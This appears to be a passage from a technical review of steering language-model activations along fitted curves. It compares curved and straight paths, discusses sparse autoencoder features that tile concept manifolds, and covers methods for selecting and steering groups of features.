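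Moving to a location can work very well when the location comes from labelled examples of the concept. A region from an unsupervised method might not be that location. On the larger models, prompting with a plain instruction still did better than every other method when averaged over the concepts.

### Following a curve

If the days of the week lie on a circle, an affine subspace that contains the circle also contains its centre and the points outside the circle in the same plane. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) steer along the curve itself. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" and similar questions about months, letters and ages, and recorded activations at layer 28.

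To get the curve, they reduce the activations to the 64 dimensions with the most variance and average those with the same right answer, which gives one centroid per day. They then fit a spline, a smooth curve made of short polynomial pieces, through the centroids in calendar order. Such a curve is an example of a manifold, a smooth set of points that has few dimensions and may be curved.

Let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be the centroids for the first and last day, and let $g(u)$ be the point at position $u$ on the curve, with $h_0 = g(u_0)$ and $h_1 = g(u_1)$. As $t$ goes from 0 to 1, the two paths are

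$$\text{straight:}\quad (1-t)h_0 + t h_1, \qquad\qquad \text{curved:}\quad g\big((1-t)u_0 + t u_1\big).$$

The straight path averages two activations. The curved path averages two positions on the curve and then looks up the activation.

In a simple case, the seven days of the week are equally spaced on a circle of radius 1, and two paths go from Monday to Thursday. Halfway along, the curved path is on the circle between Tuesday and Wednesday, while the straight path is only 0.22 from the centre. The table shows how far each midpoint is from the days.

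| Midpoint of | Tuesday, Wednesday | Monday, Thursday | Saturday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curved path | 0.45 | 1.25 | 2.00 |
| Straight path | 0.81 | 0.97 | 1.22 |

An activation on the straight path is at a similar distance from every day, so it barely indicates which day it is. The two paths nearly coincide between neighbouring days, because the midpoint of the straight one is still 0.90 from the centre.

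### Curves in the activations and in the output

Wurgaft and colleagues tested whether the model's answers follow the same shape. They took the square root of each probability the model gave to each day, which turns ordinary distance into a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. They averaged the square roots over questions with the same right answer and fitted a second curve through these averages. Then they compared distances between pairs of values in the activations with distances along this output curve.

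The steering experiment replaced the activation with each of 50 points along a path, averaged the results over 16 prompts, and added up how far the model's probabilities were from the output curve.

| Task | Correlation, curved distance | Correlation, straight distance | Straying, curved path | Straying, straight path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
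| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Distance along the activation curve predicts almost perfectly how different the model's answers are. Straight-line distance is a much less accurate predictor, particularly for ages, where two very different ages can be a short straight-line distance apart.

Steering along the curve moved the probability from Monday to Tuesday, Wednesday and then Thursday. Steering along the straight path made the probability jump between days that aren't neighbours, which Wurgaft and colleagues call teleportation. Near the middle of that path, unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single day. In the idealised circle, Tuesday and Wednesday would still be the closest days to the midpoint, so the jumps must depend on the shape of the real curve or on how the later layers process it.

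Part of this success is expected, because the experimenters made the curve pass through the centroids for Tuesday and Wednesday in the right order. The model should therefore say "Tuesday" when the activation reaches Tuesday's centroid. A second, more informative experiment starts from a path along the output curve and searches for activations that would produce those outputs. In all four tasks, the activations it found were closer to the fitted curve than to the straight line. For months, the measure of fit ($R^2$) was 0.75 for the curve and 0.32 for the line. The curve fit less well for ages, at 0.47 compared with 0.24 for the line.

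In MAXBENCH, Appapogu and colleagues also fitted the curve with some days missing. On Gemma-3-27B, the curve scored 1.93 when fitted to all seven days and 1.84 when some were left out. The corresponding scores were 1.71 and 1.69 on Llama, and 1.73 and 1.64 on Qwen. The stretches between known days are therefore usable. But the curve has no consistent advantage over a flat subspace. It scored clearly higher than factor analysis on Gemma-3-27B, about the same on Qwen, and lower on Llama.

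### When a curve is worth fitting

Wurgaft and colleagues' two paths end at the same centroid, so someone who only wants the model to say "Thursday" can replace the activation with Thursday's centroid and ignore the route. The curve helps with reaching intermediate values, such as making a character slightly older, and with changing a value in small steps without getting nonsense in between.

Like the full relocation of the previous section, this intervention replaces the whole activation. It works for questions with a one-word answer because the model needs little else at that layer. In one experiment by Wurgaft and colleagues, however, the intervention has to preserve some content. They assigned an arbitrary word to each position on a 5 × 5 grid and gave Llama long sequences of words from a random walk on it. The model's activations came to reflect the grid. After fitting a curved sheet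 to the activations, they could steer along the rows with little change in the column, and along the columns with little change in the row, while steering along straight paths again produced jumps.

They also fitted a curve to a small video model that predicts the next frame of a driving game. The correlation between the two distances was 0.99 along the curve and 0.06 along a straight line. This is weaker evidence than the Llama comparisons, because they computed the model's "output" over positions from the distances between activations and centroids, so the two distances aren't independent. The predicted frames are better evidence, as they showed the car moving smoothly uphill on the curved path and a blurred car on the straight one.

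All of this requires values with a known order and labelled examples of each. Animals have no such order, so MAXBENCH could test the curve only on the days. Wurgaft and colleagues list refusal, sycophancy and persuasion as concepts for future work and say that the right shape for them is unclear. It may be several shapes added together. Wurgaft and colleagues also looked only at the next token, whereas sycophancy would show up over a whole answer.

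### SAE features that tile a curve

An SAE may already have found such a curve without anyone noticing, because it spreads the curve across several features. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways this can happen. An SAE captures a curve if a small, fixed group of features, usually all active together, reconstructs every point on it. It tiles the curve if each feature is active only on one stretch, so that one feature responds to Monday and another to Thursday.

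The sparsity penalty gives an SAE a reason to tile. Suppose the features' decoder vectors have length 1 and are evenly spaced around a circle. A point on a decoder vector needs one feature at strength 1. A point halfway between two neighbours, which are an angle $\delta$ apart, needs both, and their strengths add up to

$$\frac{1}{\cos(\delta/2)}.$$

The sum is 1.41 with four features, 1.11 with seven, and 1.02 with sixteen. Each extra feature lowers the sum by less than the last. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) reports the same trend in SAEs trained on a toy circle, which could slightly reduce their total loss by using more and sparser features. It warns that a large SAE might use its features on such curves instead of learning rarer concepts.

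Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture happens under certain conditions. The curve must lie in a $k$-dimensional space that exactly $k$ features span, the SAE must rebuild the curve accurately, and no two decoder vectors may have a cosine of $1/(2k-1)$ or more. For a circle, that limit is one third. Neighbouring features in a ring of seven have a cosine of 0.62, well above it. (The proof also assumes an ideal encoder, which a trained SAE only approximates.)

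In tests with artificial curves, the SAE captured the curves best when it used about four features per activation. With fewer, it broke them into unrelated pieces. With more, many redundant features were active at each point and became less specific, which Bhalla and colleagues call dilution. They report that SAEs for real language models mostly show both problems, splitting some parts of a curve too finely and covering others several times over.

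This could explain why steering with one SAE feature often works poorly. On the seven-day circle, with a feature for each day, adding the decoder vector for Thursday, $(-0.90, 0.43)$, to an activation at Monday, $(1, 0)$, gives $(0.10, 0.43)$. That point is less than halfway from the centre to the circle, in the area where no day is clear. Adding five times the vector gives $(-3.50, 2.17)$, which is roughly in Thursday's direction but about four times as far from the centre as the circle is. To reach Thursday, you have to turn Monday's feature off at the same time.

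### Steering a group of features

In principle, a tiled group could replace a fitted curve. You would turn Monday's feature down while turning Tuesday's up, then do the same with Tuesday's and Wednesday's. The activation would follow the short lines between neighbours and stay close to the circle. You would need to know which features belong to the group and in what order.

Similar decoder vectors are a poor guide to membership. On the seven-day circle, Monday's vector has a cosine of 0.62 with Tuesday's but −0.90 with Thursday's, so a search for similar vectors would miss half the week. Bhalla and colleagues look at which features are active together instead. They record each feature as on or off, $s_i = 1$ or $0$, and fit an Ising model, which physicists use for interacting magnets:

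$$P(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i b_i s_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j\Big).$$

The coupling $J_{ij}$ is positive if two features tend to be active together and negative if they tend not to be, after accounting for all the other features. Features for Monday and Thursday should rarely be active together, so their coupling should be strongly negative, which links them as clearly as a positive coupling would. On the artificial data, the couplings recovered the right groups without labels. In a language model, the method found known curves and new ones. The researchers say that features with mixed roles make this kind of search unreliable, but they consider it the best option available with current SAEs.

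Steering with a group takes more than finding it. Bhalla and colleagues describe steering from one centroid to another, for example from Wednesday to Thursday, and the model's answers changed smoothly. Those days are neighbours, so even a straight line between them would have stayed close to the curve.

There is more evidence on steering with groups of similar features, though it doesn't involve curves. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* starts with the usual method, which ranks features by how well they separate two sets of texts and steers with the top $k$. The ranking was a rough guide, since some sets steered better when the researchers replaced the lower half of the top 100 with random features ranked slightly lower. Their method therefore gives some of the $k$ places to the top features' nearest neighbours by cosine similarity, and reduces each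 neighbour's strength according to how similar it is.

The change helped in all 24 comparisons, across two models, three tasks and four ways of ranking features. The average gain was about 1.4 percentage points, and the largest was 4.5, on the task of making Llama-2-7B's output less toxic. The neighbours here are probably fragments of one split feature, so it makes sense to turn them up together. This would make less sense on a tiled curve, where Tuesday's and Wednesday's features stand for different answers and turning both up leaves the activation between the two days.
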